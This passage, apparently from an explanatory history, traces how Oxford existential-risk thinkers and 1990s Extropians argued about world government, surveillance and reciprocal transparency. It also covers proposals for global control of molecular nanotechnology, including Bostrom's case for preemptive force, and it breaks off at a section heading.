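# Singletons, Global Coordination and Surveillance in Oxford Existential-Risk Philosophy

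## Who were the Oxford existential-risk philosophers, and what problem led them to world government?

The Oxford existential-risk philosophers were a loose group of researchers who, in the first decades of this century, studied how humanity might destroy itself and what could prevent it. Most of them worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a small research centre that the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at the University of Oxford in 2005. Some had trained in subjects other than philosophy, and they never shared a political programme. In part of their best-known work, they ask whether humanity can survive its own inventions while power stays divided among some two hundred states, or whether it would need a single highest authority, perhaps one able to watch everybody.

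The group's interest in world government is surprising, because several members had spent the 1990s in a movement whose most vocal wing wanted as little government as possible.

### Transhumanists and Extropians

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to extend human lifespan and abilities beyond present limits. Its adherents discuss drugs and implants that sharpen the mind, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them) and "uploading", the transfer of a mind to a computer. Bostrom (1998), in *What is Transhumanism?*, wrote that the view is new because it drops an assumption found in most political thinking, that human nature stays fixed while wealth and institutions change.

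The Extropians gave the movement its first organised form. Max More, a British emigrant to California, launched *Extropy* magazine with Tom Morrow in 1988, and they founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. According to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the Institute mattered most for its email list, where people from scattered hobby groups (cryonics, space colonisation, life extension) met and argued. He concedes that the quality of such lists varied, "putting it mildly", but thinks the best exchanges were well ahead of anything in print.

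In a selection of posts from September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the "singularity", a predicted point at which superhuman intelligence makes further change too fast or too strange to foresee. The economist Robin Hanson, later a research associate of FHI, objected that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its usual rate, output would double about every two years. He doubted that this was fast enough for a singularity.

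More set out the group's politics in a statement of principles that he revised every few years. The version he posted to the list in July 1996, *The Extropian Principles* (More 1996), has five headings. The last is "Spontaneous Order", meaning order that grows out of voluntary dealings without a central plan. More argued that market prices carry more information than any person or organisation could gather, so no body of experts can run a complex society well. He also objected to central control on grounds of liberty. He rejected coercion even for the "good of the whole", and promised to resist anyone who used the state to impose a judgment about which self-experiments were safe. "We seek neither to rule others nor to be ruled," he wrote. He listed democracy with tribalism, feudalism and authoritarianism as something society was evolving away from.

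In the same document, More also attacked "apocalyptic environmentalism" for its doomsday predictions and its wish to slow growth. The Extropians were not simply reckless, since he favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies". But a committed Extropian in 1996 distrusted both governments and people who predicted catastrophe.

The tone softened fairly soon. In *Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) told the list in October 1998 that he had replaced "Spontaneous Order" with "Open Society". In the new text, *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, More (1998) treats law and government as possible means to happiness and progress, and endorses the rule of law. He still rejects central control by experts and opposes "dangerous concentrations of coercive power", of which a world government would be an extreme case.

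By then the movement had a second organisation, the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded in early 1998 to serve transhumanists of all political views and to shed the cultish reputation of some earlier gatherings. The Association chose the sociologist James Hughes as its secretary after a meeting in 2001. Hughes (2001), in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, called the movement's usual politics a "militant version" of the libertarianism typical of affluent American internet culture, and credited the Association with building a broader liberal democratic foundation. He had a stake in that contrast, but his description of the movement as libertarian agrees with More's own text and with Bostrom's remark that early extropianism had a "clear libertarian flavor".

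### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom arrived at Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow by 2003. In 2005 James Martin, a computing entrepreneur turned futurist, gave the university more than £70 million, a small part of which paid for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). FHI was planned as three years of work by a handful of people, but it lasted nineteen years and had around 40 staff at its peak. It closed in April 2024 after a long quarrel with the Faculty of Philosophy. The best inside account is Sandberg (2024), *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a final report that he admits is not unbiased.

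Much of the early work was on the ethics of human enhancement, a transhumanist subject. Work on catastrophic risk grew alongside it, with a conference and an edited book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in 2008. Around 2010 the enhancement work wound down, and artificial intelligence (AI) became a main concern.

Six people recur in this history. Bostrom directed the institute throughout. Anders Sandberg, a Swede with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, worked there from January 2006 until it closed. Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, also joined early. He helped to found effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and in 2020 published *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk for general readers. Eric Drexler, the engineer whose *Engines of Creation* (1986) was the first book-length account of building objects atom by atom, joined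 in 2011. Stuart Armstrong joined the same year to research AI safety. Allan Dafoe came in 2017 to set up an AI governance programme, which became FHI's largest team before leaving the university in 2021.

The journalist Tom Ough (2025) calls Bostrom, Sandberg and Drexler Extropians in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of his book on people who work against catastrophe. The archive of the Extropian mailing list supports this for Bostrom and Sandberg. Bostrom was posting by 1996, the date of an email containing a racist claim about intelligence, which he repudiated in a public apology in January 2023. In early 1999 Sandberg replied to a subscriber who hoped that the singularity would hurt the government. He quoted a fellow libertarian's wish that government might get "lost in the shuffle", then added that using singularities to get rid of bad government was a bit like sharpening pencils with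 X-ray lasers. Drexler's link looks looser. Max More put his books on the Extropian reading list, and list members argued about his ideas, but this doesn't show that he took part. Ord came by a different route, which Ough traces to Peter Singer's argument that anyone who would ruin a coat to save a drowning child should also pay to save a distant one. Armstrong and Dafoe became involved through AI. About half of the group, including its founder, Bostrom, therefore came from the Extropians.

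### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Because the definition includes lost potential, a world that people could never improve might well count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. A plague that killed a billion people would be horrific, but it would not count if the survivors could rebuild.

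Before he had a post at Oxford, Bostrom was looking for a way to make existential risks a subject for philosophers. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) argued that some problems threaten "the very survival" of intelligent life, and that each specialist sees too little of them. One of his examples was the Doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived and the philosopher John Leslie developed. Suppose an urn is equally likely to hold ten numbered balls or a million, and you draw number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten if the urn holds ten balls and one in a million if it holds a million, so you should now be about 99.999% sure that it holds ten. Carter and Leslie apply the same reasoning to birth order, concluding that a person who finds she is roughly the sixty-billionth human should think it more likely than before that few humans are still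 to come. Bostrom had once thought the argument flawed, but by 1997 he was no longer sure. Most people who encounter it reject it, but they disagree about why.

Two later arguments explain why extinction became the centre of the institute's work. Bostrom's 2003 paper on "astronomical waste" began from the utilitarian premise that the happiness of possible future people counts. If humanity could one day settle much of the universe, every year of delay wastes an immense amount of possible happiness, but extinction would forfeit all of it, so on this view safety matters far more than speed. This is an argument against the Extropian preference for surging ahead, though it will not persuade anyone who rejects the premise.

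The other argument is empirical. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall used the fossil record to put an upper bound on how often natural hazards wipe out a species like ours. Sandberg describes the result as a strong case that human activity is the greater danger. If so, survival depends on what people choose to build and whether they can make those choices together.

### Why two states build a weapon that neither wants

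In a global coordination problem, every state or person would gain if all cooperated, but each has reason not to, even when everyone agrees about the goal.

Suppose two states, North and South, could each build a new weapon that endangers its owner as well as its rival. Higher scores mean better outcomes for a state. If neither builds the weapon, both are reasonably safe and score 8. If only one builds it, that state can dictate terms and scores 10, while the other scores 1. If both build it, neither gains an advantage, both have paid for an arsenal, and both risk an accident or war, so each scores 3.

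| | South refrains | South builds |
|---|---|---|
| **North refrains** | North 8, South 8 | North 1, South 10 |
| **North builds** | North 10, South 1 | North 3, South 3 |

North's government has to decide without knowing what South will do. If South refrains, North gets 10 by building and 8 by refraining. If South builds, North gets 3 by building and 1 by refraining. Building is better for North either way, and the same reasoning applies to South. Both therefore build and get 3 each when they could have had 8, even though neither has miscalculated. A treaty alone doesn't change this, because breaking it leaves the payoffs the same.

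Real states face each other year after year, which can help. Suppose each threatens to build forever if the other builds once. A state that cheats then scores 10 in the first year and 3 in every later year, while a state that keeps the agreement scores 8 every year. If the contest has no fixed end, keeping the agreement is the better choice as long as a government values next year's score at least two-sevenths as much as this year's. Arms control between rivals is therefore possible without a higher authority. But the threat fails against a weapon that lets its first owner disarm or destroy the rival at once, because the rival could not retaliate the next year. Bostrom and his colleagues worried about technologies of that sort.

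If a power can take 4 points from any state that builds, building alone yields 6, which is less than the 8 from mutual restraint. Building against a builder yields −1, which is less than the 1 from refraining. Both states therefore refrain and score 8, and the power never has to punish either. Any penalty above 2 would work if the enforcer always detected building. If it catches builders only some of the time, a penalty of 4 deters them only when the chance of detection is above one half. A weapon that is easy to hide therefore requires harsher punishment or closer monitoring, which is how surveillance enters the argument.

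The enforcer is also dangerous, because a power that can take 4 points from North for building a weapon can take them for any other reason. If it takes 3 a year from each state as tribute, they are left with 5, still better off than in the arms race. If it takes 6, they are left with 2, which is worse than the arms race. Neither state could stop it from taking 6, since the authority only works if neither can resist it. A world authority would also have no foreign rival to check it, and if it turned tyrannical and could never be removed, the result would itself be an existential catastrophe under the definition above. FHI's researchers were aware of this danger from early on, and the 2008 book covers totalitarianism alongside asteroids and nuclear war.

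### World government on a libertarian mailing list

Bostrom made the enforcement argument well before there was an institute. In August 1997, in a thread on the Extropian list about stopping the spread of weapons, he wrote that one possible answer "is a world government", and asked whether anybody had a better idea. *Hanson antiproliferation method?* was partly a reply to people who defended each individual's right to own a nuclear bomb. Bostrom objected that one bomb could kill more than a million people, and that probably more than one person in a million would use it. With about six billion people alive, that makes 6,000 users and six billion dead. The estimate is crude, since it gives everyone a bomb and assumes that no two bombs fall on the same city, but if it were ten times too high, 600 million people would still die.

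He put world government forward as a possible answer, without recommending it, and asked for alternatives. The following July he circulated draft answers to frequently asked questions about transhumanism. According to one, survival might depend on whether the world's leaders could agree to prevent hostile military uses of new technology and enforce that agreement. A subscriber signing as JF (1998), in *Re: FAQ: Society and Politics*, accepted the point but doubted that the nation state would still have much power by then, if it existed at all. Subscribers to the list generally accepted the danger, and many also expected the institutions that might contain it to lose their power or disappear.

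Bostrom later used a broader concept than world government, the "singleton", which he defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *The Future of Human Evolution* he argued that if evolution, left to itself, leads to a bad outcome, only a singleton could avert long-term disaster, and he added that a singleton need not be a government.

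Bostrom raised world government on the Extropian list eight years before FHI existed, so he did not come to the idea at Oxford. Nothing in his posts suggests that he ever shared More's view of coercion. Others on the list discussed the dangers of new technology at length. The question is why, among people who mostly hoped government would shrink or disappear, worry about the technologies they most looked forward to led some of them to consider an authority more powerful than any state has ever been.

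## How did transhumanists of the 1990s argue about surveillance?

To punish people for building a forbidden weapon, an authority first has to find them, which means watching many people who aren't building one. But the Extropians' longest argument about surveillance began with an article about street cameras, which the science-fiction writer David Brin published in the December 1996 issue of *Wired*. List members argued about it that month, and again in November 1997 and March 1998, when some had read the manuscript of his book, *The Transparent Society* (1998). Brin was not an Extropian by temperament. In *Unmasked Society*, a newspaper profile from February 1997, the journalist Zack Stentz describes him comparing young believers in the free market to the student Marxists of the 1930s. But he joined the list's debate and argued as forcefully as his critics.

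### Two cities full of cameras

In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the book's first chapter, Brin compares two imaginary cities of the near future. Both have a camera on every lamp post, and street crime has nearly vanished. In one city only the police see the pictures, while in the other anyone can use a wristwatch to view any camera, including those inside police headquarters and in the room where officers monitor the streets. Homes in the second city stay private. A woman walking home at night there checks around the next corner before she turns it, and a police officer arrests a shoplifter with great care because strangers may be watching.

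Brin thinks people will have to live in one city or the other. Cameras get smaller and cheaper every year, and the rich, the police and criminals will have them whatever the law says. He borrows the novelist Robert Heinlein's line that privacy laws only "make the bugs smaller". Some of his evidence is weak. He reports that after the English town of King's Lynn installed sixty cameras, crime in and near the watched areas fell to one seventieth of its old level, but he offers no comparison with a similar town without cameras, and a fall that large is hard to believe. His forecast doesn't depend on this evidence, since towns will buy cameras as long as they think cameras work.

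Many people on the Extropian list expected encryption to protect privacy by scrambling messages so that only someone with the right key could read them. Brin answered that a wasp-sized drone on your ceiling could film each keystroke before the computer encrypted anything.

Brin argues that if nobody can stop surveillance, the remaining choice is who gets to do it. In his view, people and governments correct their mistakes only when somebody criticises them, and leaders, who need criticism most, are also best placed to suppress it. A free society therefore has to be able to see what its leaders do. This principle, reciprocal transparency, requires that citizens be able to watch anyone in power who can watch them. Brin says he likes privacy, but he thinks freedom cannot exist without accountability, whereas free people can vote to give themselves privacy.

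He also thinks openness protects some privacy. Diners in a restaurant rarely stare at each other, because the others would catch them. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, a snoop could poke a hole and watch for as long as he liked.

### The cypherpunks' answer

Brin's chief opponent in December 1996 was Hal Finney, a programmer who worked on the email encryption program PGP. Finney belonged to the cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers and activists who wanted everyone to have strong encryption. He opened by telling the list that Brin was proposing "that privacy is evil". Hanson (1996), in *Brin on Privacy*, defended Brin up to a point. He agreed that a huge loss of privacy was coming and that talk of a golden age of privacy missed this. But he asked why Brin treated some things as fixed (cameras in public, vast databases) and others as open to choice (cameras in police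 stations, bans on cameras indoors). He found the analysis hard to take seriously without a reason for this distinction. Brin replied that he couldn't follow the question and that he didn't insist these were the only choices. He argued that ordinary people would lose their privacy regardless, while the powerful might still manage to keep theirs.

Finney said he was content to wait and see whether Brin's forecast came true, but he objected to Brin's advocacy. As Finney recalled, an early draft of Brin's book had proposed forbidding any message that the average person couldn't read, and Brin had doubted only whether this was practical, not whether it was right. Brin said he believed the opposite of what Finney attributed to him.

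Finney defined privacy as control over information about oneself, and freedom as control over one's own actions, so that privacy extends freedom to information. People who leave a small town for the anonymity of a big city gain privacy, and with it the freedom to live as they choose. A year later Eric Watt Forste, another subscriber, wrote that cypherpunks want to control the spread of information about themselves, which is different from wanting to prevent it.

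There was also a political hope behind this. Finney explained that if two people deal under pseudonyms and pay in untraceable electronic cash, a state can hardly enforce a minimum wage between them, and that some libertarians expected the state to collapse for lack of taxes. In *brin on privacy* (1996), John Clark, a libertarian on the list, gave a technical reason for such confidence. He pointed out that a small increase in the effort of encrypting a message multiplies the effort of breaking it. Each binary digit added to a key doubles the number of possible keys, so twenty extra digits mean about a million times as much work for an attacker who has to try them all. A government's computers are faster than a citizen's, but not by enough to keep up. Clark was right about this, but encryption doesn't stop the drone on the ceiling from watching.

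Brin replied to Finney that privacy, unlike freedom, is relative. He argued that two people's freedom can grow together, but one person's privacy may prevent the other from discovering a plan against them. He listed five dangerous centres of power (government, wealthy oligarchs, criminals, religions and the technical elite) and complained that Finney discussed only government. Brin argued that encryption would also serve the other four, probably better than it would serve the poor.

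Brin also asked for one example of a society that became freer by giving its poor masks to hide behind. Finney offered the American Revolution, arguing that the colonists had grown used to being left alone. Brin saw the same revolution as a victory for accountability, so the example settles very little. Clark's reply was stronger. He mentioned the people who supplied false identity papers to Jews under the Nazis, and asked whether Brin also opposed the secret ballot. Brin pointed to ancient Athens as a democracy without one. But a voter is less free if her landlord can see how she votes, and I think that is enough to refute the claim that secrecy never helps the weak.

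Some list members took a middle position. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a leading voice on the dangers of AI, argued that citizens are freer the more they know about officials and the less officials know about them. He therefore wanted complete privacy for citizens and none for government "except for secret weapons and such", with officials filmed around the clock. Hanson pointed out that "and such" could cover a lot, since a government whose trading partners all know its negotiating position will get worse deals, though openness might be worth that disadvantage.

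Brin relied mostly on shame to make the powerful give up their secrets. He argued that powerful people need employees, employees leak, and a mature public would come to see encryption as rude and a little silly. Clark (1996), in *Brin on Privacy*, answered that you can't shun a man for keeping secrets when "the fact that I have a secret is a secret". Clark also reposted a manifesto by the cypherpunk Tim May for a subscriber who had asked about "crypto anarchy". The manifesto welcomes anonymous markets while admitting that they would allow "abhorrent" trade in assassinations and extortion.

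### Surveillance society or transparent society?

By November 1997 some subscribers had read Brin's manuscript. In *Transparent Society*, Damien Sullivan (1997) wrote that he liked most of it, and described it as more an attempt to change attitudes than a tight logical argument. He also corrected Finney's account of Brin's position on encryption. Sullivan reported that, in the version he had read, Brin proposed a tax on encryption, not a ban, and pseudonyms that would expire after about twenty years and reveal their owners. Finney had been describing an older draft, so both accounts may be accurate.

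Hanson (1997), in *Transparent Society*, thought the weakest part of Brin's book was its premise that everybody is as suspect as a government. Brin wanted officials to be open, saw no principled difference between officials and anyone else, and so opposed encryption for ordinary people. Hanson replied that there are much stronger historical reasons to worry about governments than about ordinary people.

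The most damaging criticism came from Wei Dai, a cryptographer. He distinguished a surveillance society, where only the government can spy on people, from a transparent society, where everyone can spy on everyone, because the debate kept confusing the two. Dai thought the world would be better if everybody wore a chip that let others read their thoughts, since so much waste comes from people hiding things, but he doubted that a transparent society would come about. The rich would keep buying privacy through country houses and bug-proof offices, he wrote, and whoever paid for the cameras and codebreaking would have no reason to share the results. Arguing for a transparent society might therefore make a surveillance society much more likely while barely improving the slim chances of a transparent one. Sullivan had already told Finney that dossiers on him would not be so bad if he held equivalent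 dossiers on those in power, but Dai's argument suggests that he would probably not get them.

In March 1998 Reilly Jones attacked transparency from a more conservative direction, calling it a "monkish ideal" in *"Transparent" Monoculture* (Jones, 1998). Monks and Puritan villagers could watch over one another because they shared a morality, he argued, but the practice would break down between communities whose ideals conflict. Sullivan defended the book with the phrase "Mutual Assured Surveillance". On his account Brin doesn't ask anyone to be good, because openness results from everybody wanting to pry into everybody else's business. But he conceded that a better objection than Jones's was that transparency might work too well, as it does in villages. Beth Givens, who ran a privacy organisation in San Diego, had made a similar point to Stentz. She said that two-way watching assumes a far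 more tolerant society than ours, and does nothing about people who feel they have nothing to hide and enjoy policing their neighbours.

### Hanson's forecast

Hanson eventually set out his own view at length in *Privacy and Policy*. He takes from the computer scientist Mark Miller the idea that privacy will become more uneven, with much less of it in some parts of life and much more in others. In the physical world, he expects cameras on buildings, cars and people to record nearly everything done in public, as well as casual conversations. Online, encryption could let two strangers exchange information and money with almost no risk of eavesdropping, provided neither room is bugged.

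People could also do business under lasting false identities, which Hanson calls "nyms". He doubts many would bother. A virtual doctor who wants to dodge income tax can't let her patients notice that she shares her jokes, her way of speaking or her holidays with a real person, and she can never meet a colleague face to face. A programmer who takes short, well-defined jobs might manage it. Most people want credit for what they do and like to talk about the books they buy, so he expects them to live mostly under their own names, with much less privacy than before.

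One drawback he foresees is conformity. Suppose nearly everyone wears a hat, and the few who refuse are mostly people whom others avoid for different reasons. Sensible people will then wear hats so they aren't mistaken for one of them, even if almost everybody privately thinks hats are stupid. If strangers can look up what you do, the same pressure will apply to many more habits.

Brin asks whether we want to see what the powerful are doing, and most people say yes. Hanson suggests that the case for openness looks much weaker if we hold the privacy of the powerful constant and ask how much privacy everyone else should have. Since nobody knows how any of this will turn out, he favours small steps that leave room for experiment: legal encryption, cars without licence plates, and owners free to set their own rules about recording on their premises. He is relaxed about crime, because an extortionist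 may find it easier to send an anonymous threat but much harder to carry it out unseen. This argument applies only to crimes that require a visible act in public.

### Does seeing the police make you their equal?

Ten years after the book, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) made the best-known version of the objection from power in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*. If a police officer asks for your identity card, the officer can search databases, open a file on you or put you on a watch list. You can ask for the officer's card in return, but you can do little with it. In *Privacy and Power*, the same essay on his own site, Schneier suggests treating a person's existing power as an exponent applied to new information. With invented numbers, if you and the officer each learn ten things about the other, and your power is 1 and the officer's is 3, your gain is 10 and the officer's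 is 1,000, so an equal exchange widens the gap in power. He concludes that forcing openness on government is generally good and forcing it on ordinary people is generally bad, which is close to what Yudkowsky had told the Extropians in 1996.

His best example arguably supports Brin's argument. A seventeen-year-old murder suspect secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective had denied under oath that the interrogation took place. Prosecutors then offered the boy seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective faced a perjury charge.

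Brin replied in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that weak people have always dealt with strong ones by pooling their power in unions and campaigning organisations, and by setting elites against one another. He also asked who would decide which people were powerful enough to be watched. He thought elites would write the definition and then exploit every exception.

This is a fair objection to Schneier's one-way rule. But Brin's reply relies on judges, regulators and campaigning organisations to do the equalising, and a camera feed is useful only to citizens who already have them. A reader on Schneier's page also objected that a transparent society has to trust the government not to keep secret lists, and anyone who trusts it that far could just as well trust it to respect privacy. Brin could answer that leaks make secret lists hard to keep, but leaks also expose breaches of privacy.

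### The threat that stayed at the edge

Nearly all of this debate concerned who watches whom. Participants worried about tyranny, or else about crime, snooping and small-town conformity. Sullivan's list of Brin's attitudes did mention a ruined city, but as the cause of a public panic that would be bad for liberty, and so as a reason to compromise with public fears beforehand. Yet three months earlier, on the same mailing list, Bostrom had asked what could stop people from using privately owned nuclear bombs.

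The two subjects came up together briefly in July 1998, when a subscriber reported a talk by the novelist James Halperin. Halperin expected criminals and terrorists to get weapons so destructive that society would need an infallible lie detector to identify dangerous people. Another subscriber, Mark, answered "So what?" and told everyone to adapt. Anders Sandberg thought Mark was underestimating the problem. A later post in the thread, apparently Sandberg's, said that restricting many of these technologies would be hard or impossible, and that nobody had shown that a defence exists against all of them. Mark advised people to be elsewhere when the destruction happens.

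Reciprocal transparency offers little more help than that. It deters people who fear exposure, but not someone willing to die in the attack. It depends on a passer-by happening to look, and it keeps cameras out of homes, where a person could assemble a weapon. To stop that person in advance, someone would have to watch indoors as well and be responsible for acting on what they saw. Bostrom later described such a system in a thought experiment, the High-tech Panopticon, and Stuart Armstrong came to defend surveillance too.

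## Why did fear of nanotechnology lead to proposals for global control?

The weapon that most worried the Extropians in the 1990s was a hypothetical one made with molecular nanotechnology, the atom-by-atom manufacturing that Eric Drexler described in *Engines of Creation*, possibly done by machines that copy themselves. Transhumanists looked forward to the technology because Drexler expected it to bring cheap goods and medicine that could repair single cells. But he also saw that a machine able to build almost anything could build weapons.

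A country that wants nuclear bombs needs uranium or plutonium, and large plants that satellites can see. Drexler's basic machine, the "assembler", would need only common elements such as carbon, a source of energy and a set of instructions. If an assembler could copy itself, twenty doublings would turn one into about a million, so its owner would not need a workforce or a large factory. The machines might also escape. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days, a scenario called "gray goo".

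### Drexler's shields

Drexler did not think a ban would work, because whoever broke it would gain a huge advantage over everyone who obeyed. He wanted cooperating democracies to reach the technology ahead of their rivals and use their lead to build "active shields". These would be vast numbers of tiny machines that, like an immune system, recognise and destroy dangerous replicators. In the meantime, researchers could use assemblers inside sealed laboratories that would destroy their contents if anyone broke in.

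The democracies would therefore control the most dangerous machines, and the shield would detect cheating by finding forbidden replicators, so officials would not need to watch the people who made them. That must have appealed to people who distrusted the police.

The plan depends on defences being ready before an attack. A machine that eats plants is probably easier to design than one that can recognise every possible plant-eating machine and harm nothing else. Rival states might also object to a foreign power's robots in their soil and air, even if that power called them a shield.

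### Why deterrence might fail

Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, addressed the problem of rival states in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a 1997 conference of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded. He thought programmable plagues and other exotic weapons mattered less than the quantity of arms that self-copying factories could produce.

Gubrud thought a mature replicator system could copy itself in fifteen minutes. At that rate, each generation of delay would leave a country with about half its rival's forces, so a government that started an hour late would face odds of sixteen to one. The race would slow only when the rivals ran short of matter and energy, perhaps within a day. In the earlier example, North and South could each deter cheating by threatening to build the next year, but with replicators, it may be too late for South to build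 by the time it notices that North has cheated.

Gubrud also thought that each side would be tempted to strike first. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because missile submarines can hide in the ocean and retaliate after an attack, but he expected swarms of tiny sensors to find them. Opposing machines would mingle throughout the sea and in orbit, so an attacker could strike everywhere at once, and no warning could arrive before an attack travelling at the speed of light. He added that advanced artificial intelligence could create similar instability without assemblers, by removing the human labour that limits how fast a country can arm.

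Gubrud's remedy was "voluntary transparency". Each state would let its treaty partners keep monitoring equipment on its territory to look for large stocks of weapons and the facilities needed to make them. This seems workable for early systems, which he expected to need vats and special raw materials. It would work much less well for mature systems that could draw materials from their surroundings and produce an arsenal in a day, because treaty partners might see nothing until the day before the arsenal was ready.

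Gubrud concluded that the world would ultimately need "in effect a single global regime" for security. He thought a world government that could become a tyranny might be undesirable, and wanted nations to keep their own laws and customs. He conceded that states would probably abandon a weak regime in a serious crisis, when they would need it. A regime strong enough to keep them from leaving would be close to the world government he wanted to avoid.

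### Guidelines, or giving the research up

The Foresight Institute began by asking developers, in guidelines that grew out of a 1999 workshop, never to build a replicator that could copy itself in the open environment. One way to comply was the "broadcast architecture", in which machines carry no instructions and stop copying when a central transmitter stops sending them. Companies and laboratories would largely regulate themselves, with no inspectorate to detect violations, though insurers might offer discounts to those that complied.

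These rules are suited to preventing accidents, since honest engineers have good reason to follow them. But *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* points out that a determined attacker could redesign the machine so that it no longer depended on the codes.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted to stop much earlier. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, he feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would lead to a "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Building a nuclear bomb requires a state's resources, but these technologies might require only knowledge and ordinary equipment. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous research. States would agree to it and inspect one another, as some had tried to do for biological weapons, and scientists would swear not to work on such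 projects. Joy admitted that this would require inspection on an unprecedented scale, which would conflict with personal privacy and trade secrets. He rejected Drexler's shield because he feared it could turn on the biosphere like an immune system attacking its own body.

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two nanotechnology researchers, replied in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that relinquishment would make the world more dangerous, because the ban would fail and would mostly slow the law-abiding people who might otherwise build defences. This argument is strong if cheating is easy to hide, but if inspectors could catch most of it, Joy's plan would at least delay the danger.

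### Could anyone catch the gray goo?

Shortly after Joy's essay appeared, Freitas (2000) tried to find out how much warning there would be by calculating how fast self-copying machines could consume the living world, a process he called "ecophagy". In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, he considered a single machine of about 70 million atoms that copies itself every hundred seconds. With unlimited food and no obstacles, its copies would use up the carbon in all living things in about two hours.

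Heat would limit the replicators more than distance would. Drifting on the wind from one release site, they would need about a month to cover the planet, but an attacker with a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to forty minutes. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules. If the last doubling took only about twelve days, the Earth's average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water. He took warming of about 4°C as roughly the threshold for immediate detection. To stay within it, the process would have to last some twenty months, which would give defenders time to respond.

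The conclusion depends heavily on the 100-megajoule figure. With a thousandth of that heat, which Drexler thought possible in theory, the last doubling could take about seventeen minutes without boiling anything. Freitas replied that nobody had a design close to that efficient. Hal Finney, Brin's old opponent, responded on the Extropian list in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000). He thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate with too many generalities, but also had "a number of concerns".

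One of Freitas's scenarios is less reassuring than his conclusion that every case he examined seems to allow early detection. He imagined solar-powered machines that float in the air and build copies of themselves from carbon dioxide. If instruments noticed them only when they blocked 1% of sunlight, defenders would have about three and a half hours before the sky went dark. Better dust monitors might give earlier warning, and the machines would multiply much more slowly once they shaded one another. But his proposed defence, a fleet of tiny robots dragging nets through the atmosphere, would need a day for one sweep, and someone would have to put 88 kilograms of robots at each of a million sites in advance.

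Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves, though computer simulations could continue. He also proposed satellite monitoring of the Earth's surface for unexplained heat and a long research programme to develop defences. Later, robots might take samples on land, at sea and in the air.

Deliberate attackers would require much closer watching, because they could let their machines multiply quietly before ordering them to destroy. In an illustrative calculation, Freitas found that about a thousand billion billion microscopic monitors could enter every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth, including human cells, once a year. He wrote of "policing authorities" and "defensive agencies", but never specified who would run these bodies or who would check what else the monitors were looking for.

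### One administration for every factory

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, who founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002, worried less about free-roaming replicators than about the "nanofactory", a desktop machine that could make a wide range of products, including more nanofactories. The dangers they listed included an unstable arms race, black markets, and abusive restrictions by whoever controlled the technology. Treder also argued in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005) that countries able to make everything at home would no longer depend on one another for trade and security, and so would have one less reason to keep the peace.

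They concluded that the safest course was a single development programme under one trusted international administration. People everywhere could have a nanofactory, but each machine would check designs before building anything, make only approved products, and resist tampering. Since most people would get cheap goods, few would have much reason to cheat.

This compromise between a ban and a free market needs far fewer inspectors than Joy's plan, but it cannot tolerate many mistakes. If someone unlocked one factory, and it and its copies each made another copy every day, there would be about a billion unlocked factories after thirty days. The administration would also have to stop governments from running their own programmes, which locks on its own machines would not do. Phoenix and Treder were therefore asking for an authority with power over states, although its everyday work would look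 like product licensing.

### Bostrom's last resort

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and accidental gray goo sixth among the ways humanity might suddenly die out, though he offered the ranking mainly as a basis for discussion. Bostrom, then at Yale, introduced the paper on the Foresight Institute's website, in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, as a "beefed-up version" of a talk at one of the institute's gatherings.

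Bostrom expected a period of vulnerability between the first destructive replicator and a reliable defence, and he repeated Gubrud's claim that nanotechnology would make both arms races and crises unstable. He recommended raising awareness of existential risks and building a framework for international action, since safety is a global coordination problem. He also proposed "differential technological development", speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that defences are ready before the weapons.

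Bostrom's most controversial recommendation was to be ready to take preemptive action as a last resort. He imagined that a leading laboratory had built an assembler, that others would soon follow, and that destructive replicators were much easier to make than defences. He hoped most states would accept temporary limits and strict verification. If one refused and persuasion failed, he thought a powerful country or coalition would have a responsibility to use force, even if that state had not attacked anyone. He added that the force should be no greater than necessary and that the attackers might owe compensation to the people of the country they struck.

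Bostrom was making a conditional recommendation here. He did not call for a permanent world government, and the same paper lists a misguided or repressive one among the existential risks, since advanced surveillance might make it impossible to overthrow. He thought humanity was much less likely to survive but stagnate, whether under such a government or otherwise, than to suddenly go extinct.

If all the facts in Bostrom's scenario were known, it would be hard to insist that sovereignty matters more than everyone's survival. But a real government would have to act on intelligence about a small, well-hidden laboratory. In 2003, a year after the paper appeared, the United States led an invasion of Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. The policy also conflicts with Gubrud's argument. If states expect a preemptive strike, they have more reason to build in secret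 and finish quickly, which is the instability Bostrom wanted to avoid.

### Hughes against the libertarian bias

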